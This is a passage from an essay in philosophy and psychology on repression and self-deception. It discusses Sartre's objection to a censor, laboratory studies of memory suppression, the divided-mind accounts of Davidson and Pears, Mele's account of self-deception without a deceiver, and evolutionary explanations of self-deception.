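According to Krickel, Boag answers by separating knowing from knowing that one knows. The person knows about her wish, but she doesn't know that she knows, because she does not attend to it. This denies Sartre's premise. Krickel objects that to avoid attending to exactly the states that cause conflict, a person would first have to know which ones they are.

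In *'Real processes' and the explanatory status of repression and inhibition*, Boag (2007) argues that neural inhibition triggered by social factors can account for repression. He can therefore reply that inhibition does the selecting. Suppose a child's parents react with horror when he voices a certain wish. Afterwards the wish makes him anxious whenever it arises, and the anxiety triggers a brain process that inhibits it. No agent has to inspect the wish first. Boag was answering Malcolm Macmillan, who had claimed that repression is a circular concept and can't refer to a real process.

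Boag is right that the explanation isn't circular if researchers can find the inhibition and its social trigger independently of the forgetting. If they could only infer the inhibition from the missing memory, the term "inhibition" would merely redescribe the forgetting. His proposal also seems to share the filter's limits, since inhibition can block a wish but can't compose a dream.

### Experiments on deliberate forgetting

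Psychologists have looked for this kind of inhibition in the laboratory, mostly with a task that Michael Anderson and Collin Green published in *Nature* in 2001. Niczyporuk (2025) describes the usual design in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*. People learn several dozen pairs, usually of words, such as BEACH and AFRICA. Then they see the first word of most of the pairs again, many times. For some pairs they must recall the second word, and for others they must keep it from coming to mind. The experimenter leaves the remaining pairs out of this phase as a baseline. Finally, people take a surprise memory test on all the pairs.

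Anderson and Green found that people recalled fewer of the suppressed words than of the baseline words. This comparison matters more than the one with words people had practised recalling, because practice alone would explain a difference there. The effect persisted when experimenters paid people for every word they got right, so people were probably not just withholding words they remembered. It also tends to appear, though less robustly, when the test uses a new cue, such as "continent, a…?" This suggests that suppression weakens the memory of AFRICA itself and not only its link with BEACH.

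Suppression usually reduces recall only slightly. In *Tracking the intrusion of unwanted memories into awareness with event-related potentials*, 32 people recalled 95% of the baseline items and 89.7% of the suppressed ones. In *Direct Suppression as a Mechanism for Controlling Unpleasant Memories in Daily Life*, 24 people learned to connect objects with unpleasant scenes. They later identified 99% of the baseline scenes and 93% of the suppressed ones, and remembered fewer details of the suppressed scenes.

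Brain-imaging studies suggest how people suppress memories. Niczyporuk reports that areas in the right prefrontal cortex become active during suppression, while activity in the hippocampus, which is involved in retrieving memories, falls below its baseline. Activity in the two regions predicts how much people later forget. The mechanism partly overlaps with the one for stopping a movement. *Preventing a Thought from Coming to Mind Elicits Increased Right Frontal Beta* reports the same rise in a brain rhythm over the right frontal area when people stopped a thought as when they stopped an action. People in that study recalled 87% of baseline words and 82.5% of suppressed ones.

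This brake seems rather imprecise. People who suppress a word also have poorer memory for unrelated things that experimenters show them shortly before or after. A censor that stopped one particular wish but let hunger through would have to be more precise.

In 2006, Bulevich and colleagues reported failures to find the effect. Wessel and colleagues published two repl\
ications from the 2000s, with 49 and 36 people, in *A multiverse analysis of early attempts to replicate memory suppression* (2020), because the literature contained so few null results. In *Suppression-induced forgetting* (2023), a preregistered study, Wiechert and colleagues tested 150 healthy people online with an experimenter present. They found almost no effect (0.03 standard deviations with the original cues and 0.06 with new ones), though they caution that running the task online may have made a difference.

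The meta-analyses are more favourable. *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression* (Clark, Todorovic and colleagues, 2025) combined 500 effects from 120 studies and found that suppression lowered recall by about 6% on average, an effect of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. The results varied a lot between studies. *Memory suppression and its deficiency in psychological disorders* (Stramaccia, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) also found the effect in healthy people, but not reliably in people with psychological disorders or high scores on related traits.

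Niczyporuk thinks the effect replicates relatively well. She draws on Nardo and Anderson's *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task* (2024) for reasons a study might miss it, such as tired or uncooperative participants. These reasons are sensible, but they also make it easy to explain away a failed replication. A replication at many sites with a preregistered protocol should be harder to dismiss. One such replication, van Schie's *Controlling Unwanted Memories* (2026), was on the programme of a psychology convention in Barcelona in May. For now, the effect seems likely to be real, small and easy to miss.

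### From suppression to repression

If the effect is real, it shows that people can keep a memory out of mind and that doing so makes it somewhat harder to recall later. This helps Boag by giving some independent support to the idea that brains inhibit memories.

But the participants know what they are doing. The experimenter tells them which words to suppress, so no part of them has to identify the dangerous ones, which is the task Sartre thought the censor could not do without awareness. Krickel distinguishes suppression, which is conscious, from repression, which is unconscious. Erdelyi rejects so sharp a distinction and thinks that laboratory work on inhibition, among other things, supports a unified theory of repression. He may be right that there is no sharp boundary, but someone still has to show that suppression can continue after people stop noticing it, and these experiments don't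 test that.

The effect is also smaller than the one Freud described. People in these studies still recall most of what they suppressed, often more than 80%, whereas Freud's patients supposedly had no access to the wish at all. Clark and colleagues did find more forgetting when people suppressed a word more often, and more for personal memories than for words or pictures. A wish that someone has pushed away for thirty years might therefore be forgotten more thoroughly than a word in an experiment, but that is an extrapolation.

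Research on thought suppression comes closer to positing a censor. When people try not to think of a white bear, they often report thinking of it more once they are allowed to stop trying. Daniel Wegner explained this rebound with two processes, an effortful search for distractions and an effortless monitor that keeps scanning for the forbidden thought. The scanning keeps the thought readily available, so it comes back when the effort ends. The monitor is quite like a simple censor, and the theory can be tested because it predicts the rebound. However, the rebound has not held up well. Niczyporuk notes that in one meta-analysis 46% of the results went the other way, and that the effect was no longer significant after correcting for small-study bias.

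Krickel describes a kind of experiment by Nikolai Axmacher and colleagues that may come closest to showing unconscious selection. People say whatever comes to mind in response to a series of words, and later try to recall their own answers. They remember fewer of the answers connected with an inner conflict, though nobody asked them to forget any. Something in them seems to treat those answers differently. A simple filter would do that, but the same thing would happen if people were too upset at the time to take in what they had said.

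## Can one part of a person deceive another?

One reply to Sartre's argument is that the part of a person that knows about a wish hides it from another part. In the 1980s the American philosopher Donald Davidson and the British philosopher David Pears divided the mind to make sense of self-deception, though Davidson's parts do much less than Pears's.

### The paradoxes of belief and intention

Sartre found two difficulties in lying to oneself. A man who deceives himself about going bald seems to have to believe both that he is going bald and that he isn't. Philosophers call this the static paradox, or the paradox of belief. His plan to fool himself also seems bound to fail, because he knows about it. They call this the dynamic paradox, or the paradox of intention.

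The paradox of belief is less serious than it looks. Davidson, in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), a collection of his essays, separates four claims about the bald man:

- He believes that he is bald.
- He believes that he is not bald.
- He believes that he is both bald and not bald.
- He does not believe that he is bald.

Davidson holds that the bald man can believe that he is bald and also believe that he isn't. But he can't believe both in a single thought, because nothing he said or did would be good enough evidence that he accepted so plain a contradiction. We also can't say that he doesn't believe he is bald, because that would contradict our own claim that he does. People often fail to put two beliefs together, but this case is odder than most because the man's belief that he is bald makes him look for evidence that he isn't, so the first belief helps to sustain the second.

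The paradox of intention is easy to solve if the self-deceiver forgets the deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives the example of an official who destroys the records of her illegal dealings and forges her own diary, knowing that she will probably forget having done so. A year later she reads the diary and believes it. In Davidson's milder example, he writes the wrong date for an unpleasant meeting in his appointment book and counts on forgetting the trick. But he doesn't regard this as a pure case of self-deception. By the time he believes the wrong date, he no longer intends to deceive himself, and he need not be irrational at any point. He is more interested in people who go on deceiving themselves while they can still see the evidence against what they believe.

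Davidson agrees with Sartre that nobody can literally lie to himself. A liar intends to present himself as believing something he doesn't, and intends his hearer not to notice that intention. To lie to himself, he would have to hide his intention from himself. But Davidson thinks self-deception requires less. A bald man can choose a flattering mirror and soft lighting to feel less bald, without hiding from himself that he is doing so.

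### Carlos and the driving test

Davidson's main example is Carlos, who is about to take his driving test. He has failed it twice, and his instructor doesn't sound hopeful. But he knows the examiner and trusts his charm to help him. Still, he realises that the evidence as a whole suggests he will fail.

Carlos hates failing at anything, so the thought of failing again is painful. He has to take the test, and he would feel better if he believed he was going to pass, so he sets about acquiring the belief. He may look for new evidence in his favour, or he may think a lot about the examiner and very little about the instructor. Eventually he believes he will pass. But he remains aware that the evidence is against him, and this awareness keeps him working at the belief.

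Nearly everything Carlos does here is reasonable. He wants to avoid pain, and thinking about pleasant things is a sensible way to do that. But Davidson distinguishes a reason for *having* a belief, such as that it would make one happy, from a reason for thinking the belief true. Carlos's fear of failing makes him believe he will pass, but it is no reason to think he will. Davidson thinks many common kinds of irrationality have this structure, in which one thing in the mind causes another without being a reason for it.

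A mental state can cause another without being a reason for it, and this isn't puzzling when two people are involved. Davidson imagines that he wants you to come into his garden, so he grows a beautiful flower there. You go in because you long to look at it. His wish caused yours, but it wasn't your reason for going in, and you may never have known about it. Davidson suggests that something similar can happen within one person if we think of the mind as partitioned. Within each part, beliefs and desires support one another more or less rationally. He defines the boundary between parts as the place where mental states can still cause one another but no longer serve as reasons.

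In Carlos's case, the boundary isolates a rule of reasoning. Carlos normally believes whatever his total evidence supports, as we all must most of the time to have any beliefs at all. Here his desire to avoid the conclusion causes him to stop applying the rule. In extreme cases, the boundary also isolates the belief that he will fail, which continues to motivate him. Davidson says that drawing the boundary is the irrational step, since nothing could be a good reason for ignoring one's own best standards of reasoning.

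None of these parts is an agent. Carlos himself wants to feel better and does the things that make him feel better. The parts also overlap. Both must contain much the same knowledge of driving, examiners and himself, or his two conflicting beliefs about the test wouldn't be about the same thing. Davidson sees no need to make either part unconscious. He compares the self-deceiver to "a single mind not wholly integrated", which is quite different from one mind lying to another.

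### Pears's sub-systems

Pears thought some cases needed a stronger division. In *Motivated Irrationality* (1984) he argues that a wish can't simply stand between a person's evidence and her beliefs "like a policeman directing traffic". When her beliefs go wrong in a way that looks strategic but she isn't aware of any strategy, Pears attributes the strategy to a sub-system within her. This sub-system relates to the rest of her somewhat as one person relates to another, and may notice and exploit her weaknesses.

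In *The irrational project*, Griffioen (2010) applies his theory to Agnes, whose husband Ralph comes home late, smelling of cheap perfume and with lipstick on his collar. Friends have seen him at a romantic restaurant with another woman. Agnes insists that he is faithful, but she changes the subject when her friends mention him, avoids places where she might run into him, and defends him rather too loudly.

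On Pears's theory, Agnes has a "cautionary belief", a belief that something is wrong with one of her other beliefs. Hers is that she trusts Ralph only because she wants him to be faithful. If she were conscious of this, she would probably stop trusting him. So a sub-system that has formed around her wish keeps the cautionary belief just below consciousness, in order to produce the belief that Agnes would prefer. Everything she is conscious of belongs to the main system, which doesn't know what the sub-system is doing.

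This resolves both paradoxes, since the cautionary belief and the belief it warns against are in different systems, and the main system isn't aware of any intention to deceive. Agnes doesn't even need an unconscious belief that Ralph is cheating. The theory can also explain why she is so jumpy. Griffioen compares the sub-system to a swindler who has to win back the trust of a victim who has begun to have doubts. Every new piece of evidence threatens to bring the cautionary belief to mind, and the sub-system has to hide it again.

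Pears denied that he was putting a little person inside Agnes. He called the sub-system "anthropoid" rather than homuncular, meaning that it fully has some features of an ordinary agent and lacks others. It processes information and pursues an aim, but has no consciousness of its own.

### Why would a part lie?

Mark Johnston, in *Self-Deception and the Nature of Mind* (1988), asked why a protective part would want to lie to the rest of the person. Perhaps it wants to spare Agnes pain. But then it has to know how much the main system can bear, and judge that she is better off with a comforting falsehood than with the truth. This judgement is often wrong, and Agnes may lose years to a bad marriage she could have left. The sub-system may have made an honest mistake about what is good for her, or it may be deceiving itself about this too. If it is deceiving itself, we need another sub-system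 inside it to explain how, which starts a regress.

The idea that the part is protective also doesn't fit some cases well. Griffioen mentions a man at a party who convinces himself that he can safely have one more drink before driving home. It is hard to believe that any part of him is trying to protect him. Baghramian and Nicholson, in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*, discuss a jealous man who deceives himself into thinking that his partner is unfaithful. He doesn't want it to be true, and believing it makes him miserable. A part that only sought pleasure might explain the drinker's self-deception, but not the jealous man's.

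Griffioen also doubts that Pears can give the sub-system so much knowledge and so little awareness. Pears says that we can tell from a person's behaviour that the sub-system knows what it is doing and why. He also says that it can't declare its intention or describe its basic actions. Griffioen sees three possibilities:

- The sub-system grasps its own reasons, in which case it looks like a second person after all.
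- Its reasons are hidden from it, in which case they may need to belong to some further centre of agency, and this again threatens a regress.
- It has no reasons and is just a mechanism, in which case nobody intends the deception.

I think this is a bit quick as an argument against Pears.

A cat stalking a bird pursues an aim and adjusts its tactics without being able to describe either, and nobody posits a second agent inside the cat to explain this. But the cat only has to track the bird, whereas Agnes's sub-system has to track what Agnes believes, why she believes it, and what would make her stop believing it, which is a lot for something that can't reflect on what it is doing. Pears himself admitted that we don't know how a sub-system influences the main system's thinking.

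Pears's theory may also remove the irrationality it is meant to explain. The main system believes in Ralph on the evidence that reaches it, and the sub-system pursues its aim efficiently, so neither is irrational. Davidson thought any theory of irrationality risked this, because if we explain irrationality too well, we turn it into "a concealed form of rationality". Baghramian and Nicholson quote a similar complaint from the philosopher Alfred Mele, that dividing the mind replaces self-deception with "inter-homuncular deception". A family doesn't deceive itself when the husband lies to the wife, and it isn't clear why a person should count as deceiving herself when one part of her lies to another.

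In *Irrationality and the Philosophy of Psychoanalysis* (1993), Sebastian Gardner defends Freud but rejects the idea that the unconscious is a second mind. He treats the unconscious as a source of irrational desires expressed in wish-fulfilment and in phantasy, the psychoanalysts' word for unconscious imagining. Such desires don't require a plan to deceive anyone, so Johnston's questions about the deceiver's motives don't arise. If Gardner is right, a Freudian can accept the unconscious without positing sub-systems that scheme. His account seems to fit dreams and symptoms better than it fits Agnes, who changes the subject at just the right moments.

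### What can the defenders say?

A defender of Pears can answer the question about motive by saying that the sub-system has formed around one of Agnes's own wishes and pursues that wish whether or not this is good for her. The same answer covers the man at the party, who wants to feel all right about having another drink. It also means that the sub-system doesn't have to judge what Agnes can bear, so it has nothing to deceive itself about.

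But if Agnes only wanted Ralph to be faithful, she would have a reason to find out what he was up to and perhaps to stop it. To explain why she fools herself, the defender must add that she wants to *believe* he is faithful, or to avoid the pain of thinking otherwise. That is the same motive Davidson gives Carlos, so it is less obvious what the sub-system contributes. The jealous man remains a problem. Pears allows that fear can take the place of a wish, but a frightened man may keep noticing signs of what he fears without any part of him planning it.

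As for the sub-system's knowledge, some psychologists claim that people can pursue goals unconsciously and still adapt to changing circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by John Bargh and others for this claim, but calls it controversial and notes that some philosophers doubt whether it applies to self-deception. If the research holds up, it would help Pears, because we would have to accept the division he needs even apart from self-deception. The philosopher William Talbott calls such divisions "innocent". But the research would not show that the unconscious process believes anything about Agnes's beliefs.

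John Heil objected that Davidson's picture becomes implausible once we spell out the metaphor of a divided mind, and that we can explain irrationality without dividing the mind. Amen, in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, defends Davidson against both objections. Davidson would presumably reply to the charge of implausibility that he assumes little. His boundary requires only that Carlos has thoughts he doesn't bring together, and most people have some thoughts like that.

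### Does the boundary predict anything?

On both theories, a boundary divides the self-deceiver's mind. If that boundary explains his irrationality, we should be able to say more about the boundary than that he is irrational.

Pears assigns a belief to a system according to what the belief does. If Agnes is competent to avoid her mistake, she must have the cautionary belief, and if that belief fails to correct her, it "automatically" belongs to a sub-system. By this criterion, there is a sub-system whenever someone makes a mistake she was competent to avoid. Explaining the mistake by the sub-system then puts us in much the same position as the doctor with her "blocking mechanism".

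Pears does commit himself to more than that, because he says the sub-system has a strategy. Suppose Agnes has always coped by changing the subject, and one day a friend sends her photographs of Ralph with the other woman. If she has only a habit of changing the subject, it won't help her here, and the photographs should shake her. If something in her is pursuing an aim, she should quickly find another way out, perhaps by deciding that the pictures are several years old. Pears could be wrong about this, so his theory isn't just a redescription.

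The result wouldn't settle much between Pears and his critics. If Agnes does find a new way out, the strategy might belong to a sub-system or to Agnes herself, who could be half aware of what she is doing. The more ingenious the sub-system is, the more it resembles a second Agnes. To make a sub-system testable in its own right, Pears would have to say what it can't do that Agnes can, such as understand a hint that depends on something she learned only that morning.

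Davidson's boundary commits him to less. He places one "somewhere between any (obviously) conflicting beliefs" and describes such boundaries as conceptual aids that nobody discovers by introspection. We can't find the boundary in Carlos first and then check whether he is irrational. (We can do something like this with split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain.)

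Davidson's claim that Carlos can't survey both beliefs at once without erasing the boundary between them does sound like a prediction. If his instructor makes him face his record and his hopes together, Carlos should give up one of the beliefs. But if he agrees that his record is terrible and says he will pass anyway, Davidson could say that the boundary has held. Davidson also doesn't say which of Carlos's actions each belief will guide, so the theory allows Carlos either to arrange to buy a car the day after the test or to book more lessons for that week.

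Davidson's account of Carlos has some testable consequences. Carlos should judge a friend's chances more realistically than his own, at least if he doesn't mind whether the friend fails. He should also judge his own chances more realistically if he stops caring about the test. But both predictions follow from the claim that his fear of failing causes his belief, and they don't depend on the boundary Davidson adds.

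### Does Davidson escape Sartre's charge?

Davidson escapes the charge that Sartre brought against Freud. Sartre's argument applies only to accounts in which one part of a person recognises the truth and hides it, and Davidson's account has no such part. Carlos deceives himself by using his ordinary abilities to look for evidence and to direct his attention.

But Davidson escapes by leaving out most of what a censor was supposed to explain. Sartre wanted to know how anyone can hide from himself something he knows. Davidson replies that Carlos keeps his beliefs apart, and Griffioen asks how he draws the boundary between them. If Carlos knows he is setting aside his own standard of evidence, it is hard to see how he can succeed. If he doesn't know, the boundary seems to be something that happens to him, and he looks more like a man who has made a mistake than one who has deceived himself.

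Davidson's best reply is probably that Carlos intends only some of what happens. He intends to dwell on his charm until he feels confident, and the boundary is a side effect, much as a man who drinks to cheer himself up doesn't intend to lose his balance. This is quite believable, but it weakens Davidson's claim that a self-deceiver must intend the deception. Davidson says Carlos is irrational because he stops reasoning properly, and on this reply Carlos doesn't intend to do that.

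In a later essay, "Who is Fooled?", Davidson says that his account was highly abstract and that he never meant it to reveal the psychology of self-deception or its origins. He wanted only to remove the features that make self-deception seem inconceivable. He largely succeeds, since the distinction between believing two contradictory things and believing a contradiction is a good answer to anyone who thinks self-deception is logically impossible.

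However, citing a boundary is close to redescribing what Carlos does instead of explaining how he manages it. To say that a boundary separates his beliefs is to say that he has both and doesn't put them together, which is what we wanted to understand. The useful part of Davidson's account is that Carlos is afraid of failing, so he thinks about the examiner and avoids thinking about the instructor. Perhaps there is nothing more to explain. In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) argues that self-deception seems so puzzling only because philosophers assume it must resemble one person deceiving another.

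## Can there be self-deception without a deceiver?

Sartre used the phrase "a lie without a liar" to criticise psychoanalysis, but several philosophers have since accepted something close to it as a fair description of ordinary self-deception. On their view, a person's wishes and fears can lead her to a false belief without her, or any part of her, intending to mislead anyone.

Mele has developed this view most fully. He points out that "deceive" can simply mean causing someone to believe something false. A father who sincerely but wrongly tells his son that the keys are on the desk has deceived him in this sense. If self-deception requires only this and a motive that biases the person's thinking, it doesn't require a liar.

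### A mother weighs the evidence

Mele's examples of self-deceivers include parents who convince themselves that a court wrongly convicted their child. In a smaller case, money goes missing from Ruth's purse three times in a month. Her fifteen-year-old son, Danny, was at home each time, and he has new headphones that he says a friend lent him. Danny took the money, but Ruth badly wants him to be honest and believes that he is.

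Mele describes four ways in which a desire can bias belief, all of which could be affecting Ruth. She misreads evidence against Danny, deciding that she must have miscounted the money, though she would have suspected a lodger at once. She takes some of it as evidence in his favour, reasoning that a thief would have hidden the headphones instead of leaving them on the kitchen table. Her attention is selective too. She often recalls the day he handed in a wallet he had found, but when she thinks of the purse, she soon starts thinking about something else. Finally, she looks for evidence in the wrong places. She asks Danny about the money, and then his grandmother, who adores him, but it doesn't occur to her to ask the friend about the headphones.

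Ruth has never believed that Danny is a thief and then talked herself out of it. She may have done some of these things on purpose, but that isn't the same as intending to deceive herself. Mele's example is Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father has died. She likes looking at photographs of the two of them playing, and she turns away from memories of him leaving her behind to play ball with her brothers. She ends up believing, falsely, that he loved her more than he loved anyone else. Beth chose to look at the photographs because they comforted her, but she didn't plan to acquire the belief.

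Mele gives four conditions that he thinks are together sufficient for entering self-deception. They are that the person's new belief is false, that her motives bias how she treats the evidence, that this treatment causes the belief in the normal way, and that her evidence better supports the opposite belief. None of the four requires an intention or a hidden belief in the truth. He later added two conditions, including that she consciously thinks there is a significant chance she is wrong.

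These biases can also operate without any motive. People tend to overestimate how many English words begin with "r", compared with words that have it as their third letter, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. People testing an idea also tend to look for cases that fit it. Mele suggests that a desire can trigger these ordinary habits on a particular question. If Ruth's wish makes "Danny is honest" the idea she tests, she will look for signs of honesty and find some.

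### How much evidence does she need?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele and others also appeal to the idea that people testing a hypothesis mainly try to avoid harmful mistakes. People therefore demand more evidence for a conclusion if wrongly accepting it would hurt them more.

Suppose that wrongly believing Danny to be a thief would cause Ruth 9 units of misery, and wrongly believing him honest would cause her 1, since she would only lose a little more money. If *p* is the probability that he did it, her expected misery from being wrong is 9 × (1 − *p*) if she believes him guilty and *p* if she believes him innocent. These are equal when *p* is 0.9, so that is her threshold for believing him guilty. An outsider who knew about the purse and the headphones might put the probability at 0.8. At that figure, her expected misery is 1.8 if she believes him guilty and 0.8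 if she believes him innocent, so she goes on thinking that he is innocent. A neighbour for whom the two mistakes are equally bad has a threshold of 0.5, and she thinks Danny did it.

Wrongly rejecting an unwelcome belief can also be the worse mistake, which helps with the jealous man who was a problem for Pears. If he dreads being made a fool of, wrongly trusting his partner is worse for him than wrongly suspecting her. A little evidence of an affair is then enough to convince him, although he doesn't want it to be true.

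Taken literally, though, this calculation would bring back a hidden knower. Something in Ruth would have to store 0.8 and compare it with 0.9, so part of her would know that Danny probably did it. But the stakes could have much the same effect without anything in her doing the calculation. Perhaps each sign of guilt alarms her, and she searches for an innocent explanation until she finds one, while she accepts signs of innocence as they come. She explains away the missing money on Monday and the headphones on Thursday without ever considering them together.

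This may also be why Ruth doesn't catch herself. In a commentary on Mele, the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Karen Leith argue that each step in self-deception usually looks reasonable, and that the bias shows only when someone compares many steps. In a survey of a million high-school seniors, 25% put themselves in the top 1% for getting along with others. At least 24 of every 25 of those students were wrong, but any one of them might have been right. Similarly, Ruth can examine any one of her excuses and find little wrong with it.

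### Johnston's tropism

Mark Johnston, who had asked why a protective part would lie to the rest of the person, proposed a theory in which no part lies. He called the process behind self-deception a mental tropism. A tropism in biology is a movement such as a plant's turning towards the light. The shoot bends because a growth hormone collects on its shaded side and makes the cells there grow longer. Bending helps the plant, but the plant doesn't intend to reach the light. On Johnston's theory, anxious desire leads to comforting belief in people in a similarly regular way. Ruth's belief in Danny serves to relieve her anxiety, just as bending serves to bring the plant towards the light, but she doesn't adopt the belief *in order to* feel better.

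Unlike Mele, Johnston accepts that a self-deceiver recognises the unwelcome truth at some level. On his theory, Ruth has recognised that Danny is stealing, which is why she is so anxious.

Johnston's tropism may, like a dormitive virtue, only rename what it is supposed to explain. "Anxious wishes tend to produce comforting beliefs" adds little to what we already knew about Ruth, whereas botanists can explain a plant's tropism by pointing to a hormone. Still, the theory seems testable, like the idea that the patient changes the subject out of anxious habit, because Ruth's belief should be easier to shake when something else has calmed her.

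A more serious problem is that a tropism ought to be indiscriminate. A shoot bends towards a lamp as well as the sun, but people don't come to believe everything they anxiously want to be true. Someone waiting for biopsy results may desperately want to be healthy and still expect the worst.

### Why this desire and not another?

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez raised this difficulty, now known as the selectivity problem, in another commentary on Mele. The bias about words beginning with "r" has nothing to do with what people want. People deceive themselves about some things they wish were true but not about others, even when the wishes are equally strong. Bermúdez thinks only an intention can explain the difference. In his view, the self-deceiver wants to *believe* the comforting thing and intends to get herself to believe it.

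Mele replies with the case of Don, an academic whose paper a journal has rejected. Don decides that the referees misunderstood him, and only weeks later does he see that they were right. Before he submitted the paper, he had wanted it to be ready as strongly as he later wanted the referees to be wrong, and his evidence was about as good in both cases. But he didn't fool himself into thinking the paper was ready, and he worked on it for another week.

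According to the objection, Don must have decided to deceive himself about the referees and not about whether the paper was ready. Mele answers that something must then have led Don to decide differently in the two cases, and that this might have produced the bias without any decision. Perhaps Don was keen to avoid submitting a paper that wasn't ready, but didn't much mind being wrong about the referees.

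Mele is right that an intention doesn't by itself explain why Don deceived himself in one case and not in the other, since we can also ask why he formed the intention in only one of them. But that doesn't show that the costs of error explain it. If we infer what Don feared from whether he fooled himself, "cost" is just another name for his bias. To show that the costs explain the difference, we would need to change them while leaving his desire as it was.

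In a case of this kind from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Josh loves a certain chocolate and wants it not to come from exploited farmers. If he only eats it, he loses little by wrongly thinking that it doesn't. If he works for a fair-trade organisation and could lose his credibility, he should become more sensitive to evidence of exploitation, though his desire is the same. Likewise, suppose Ruth is about to let Danny look after his grandmother's savings. Wrongly believing him honest might now also mean a loss of 9, so her threshold falls to 0.5 and she should begin to see what her neighbour sees.

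Bermúdez objects that a person could meet all these conditions and still not deceive himself. Mele and others reply that too many things affect belief for any theory to predict every case. That is reasonable, since doctors can't tell which smokers will get cancer either, but it means we have to test the theory on groups of people.

A 1987 study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda does some of this. As Mele reports, 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease associated, in its advanced stages, with breast cancer, then rated on a six-point scale how convinced they were. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than those who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article didn't threaten, the difference was much smaller and went the other way. When the reported danger was fairly modest, the women who consumed a lot were no less convinced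 than the others.

This fits Mele's theory well. The women may have read the article more critically or less carefully because it threatened them, and either way they needn't have believed it first. But the study doesn't rule out a hidden intention to stay unconvinced. It also leaves room for a more ordinary explanation, since a woman who has drunk coffee for years without falling ill has some evidence, which the men lack, that coffee isn't a serious danger to women.

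William Talbott brings intentions back for a different reason. He agrees with Mele that self-deceivers don't intend to deceive themselves, but he thinks they intentionally bias their own thinking. Ruth would rather believe that Danny is honest, whether or not he is. Talbott argues that, given this preference and some fairly ordinary assumptions, biasing her thinking has a higher expected utility for her than not biasing it. He also doubts that blind processes could make self-deceivers as resourceful as they are. If a friend said, "You only think so because he's your son", Ruth would probably have an answer, and another if the first one failed.

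Mele answers the first argument by saying that a preference can bias someone's thinking without an intention. This seems right, since a bias can be useful to someone without anybody having chosen it. The second argument is harder to dismiss. Ruth could find a new answer to each new challenge by searching for an innocent explanation whenever she is alarmed, but only if she searches fairly intelligently.

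### Is the truth in there somewhere?

Kent Bach thinks Mele's theory leaves out how close the truth is to a self-deceiver, who has to keep avoiding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results. When her teacher sends her an email headed "your class performance", she feels a flash of dread and ignores it. She seems to know she is doing badly, but Mele thinks she need only suspect it. She can believe she is doing well and also believe there is a significant chance she isn't, which would be enough to make her dread the email.

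The psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim tried to find the hidden belief in the laboratory. They defined self-deception as holding two contradictory beliefs at once while being unaware of one, with a motive determining which. In experiments they reported in the late 1970s, people listened to recorded voices and said whether each was their own. Some people wrongly denied that a voice was theirs, but their skin conductance, which rises with sweating, reacted as it usually does when people recognise their own voice. Gur and Sackeim took the denials as evidence of one belief and the skin reaction as evidence of the other.

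This seems to favour Johnston and Pears, who think the truth registers somewhere in a self-deceiver. But Mele doubts that the skin reaction shows a belief. The body may react to a familiar voice more readily than the person recognises it. Douglas and Gibbins reported in 1983 that people reacted similarly to the voices of acquaintances. So a listener may, without contradiction, have believed that the voice wasn't hers while something in her responded to its familiarity. The reaction is good evidence that something in her discriminates between voices, which is much less than Gur and Sackeim wanted to show.

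In 1984, George Quattrone and Amos Tversky published a cleverer experiment. People held a forearm in circulating cold water until they couldn't stand it any longer. The experimenters then told some of them that increased tolerance was a sign of a healthy heart, and told the others that decreased tolerance was. When they put an arm in the water again, people tended to shift their tolerance in whichever direction they had been told was healthy. Getting used to the cold can't explain both shifts, because they went in opposite directions. Trying to shift the result was also pointless, because changing how long you hold your arm in cold water doesn't make your heart healthier. Yet most people denied having tried to change their tolerance.

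Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of these people believed they hadn't tried and also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele accepts that they tried and that most of the denials were sincere, but sees no need to assume the second belief. The participants wanted a healthy heart and thought a shift in tolerance would be a sign of one. That is enough to explain what they did, whether or not anything in them believed they were doing it.

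This account seems simpler, but if people can try to do something without believing, at any level, that they are trying, then Ruth's failure to notice an intention is poor evidence that she doesn't have one. Talbott points out that Mele thereby gives up the idea that anyone who does something intentionally knows she is doing it. The cold-water study is therefore evidence against the claim that self-deceivers must secretly know what they are trying to do, but it doesn't show whether they are trying to do anything.

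### Deceiving oneself in order to deceive others

*Distal versus proximal mechanisms of "real" self-deception* (1997) points out that Mele's biases explain how people deceive themselves but not why. The biologist Robert Trivers had already proposed that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others, an idea he later developed with the psychologist William von Hippel. Liars may give themselves away by shifty eyes, sweaty palms or a croaky voice, and lying takes mental effort. Someone who believes his own falsehood avoids these problems, and other people may punish him less if they find out.

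Trivers accepted Gur and Sackeim's definition of self-deception, under which the self-deceiver still believes the truth unconsciously. As Mele notes, this fits badly with the rest of Trivers's theory. If an unconscious belief can make the skin sweat, it might give the deceiver away, so he would do better not to believe the truth at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several other objections. Some data suggest that people trust strong self-deceivers less than others. People are also poor at detecting lies, so it isn't clear why liars would need so much protection. Not caring about the truth would work as well, and would leave the liar with accurate beliefs to act on. Self-deceivers also often fool only themselves. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen thinks the capacity for self-deception is a by-product of other features of the mind, and that evolution didn't select for it.

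Suppose a man is selling a car that he sincerely but wrongly believes to be reliable. By Sartre's standard he is mistaken, not lying, and natural selection has no intentions. So "deception" here is a label for a function. But the claim about that function is substantive: people have such biases partly because misleading others benefited their ancestors. If so, we would expect the man to overrate his car more when he has a buyer to convince than when he is only wondering whether it will get him to work. If he overrates it equally in both cases, that would be some support for Van Leeuwen's view. We wouldn't learn much from either result about how he comes to overrate it.

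### Can a process intend to mislead?

Talbott counts an action as intentional if it depends on the person's beliefs and desires in a way that responds to evidence and reasoning, none of which has to be conscious. The LessWrong post *Algorithmic Intent* (Zack_M_Davis, 2020) goes further and treats intent as, among other things, whatever causes optimised behaviour, meaning behaviour that systematically brings about outcomes that rank high by some recognisable preference. We can attribute a goal to a system when this predicts its effects more easily than a detailed model of its workings would. The post calls such intent "algorithmic" to distinguish it from conscious intent.

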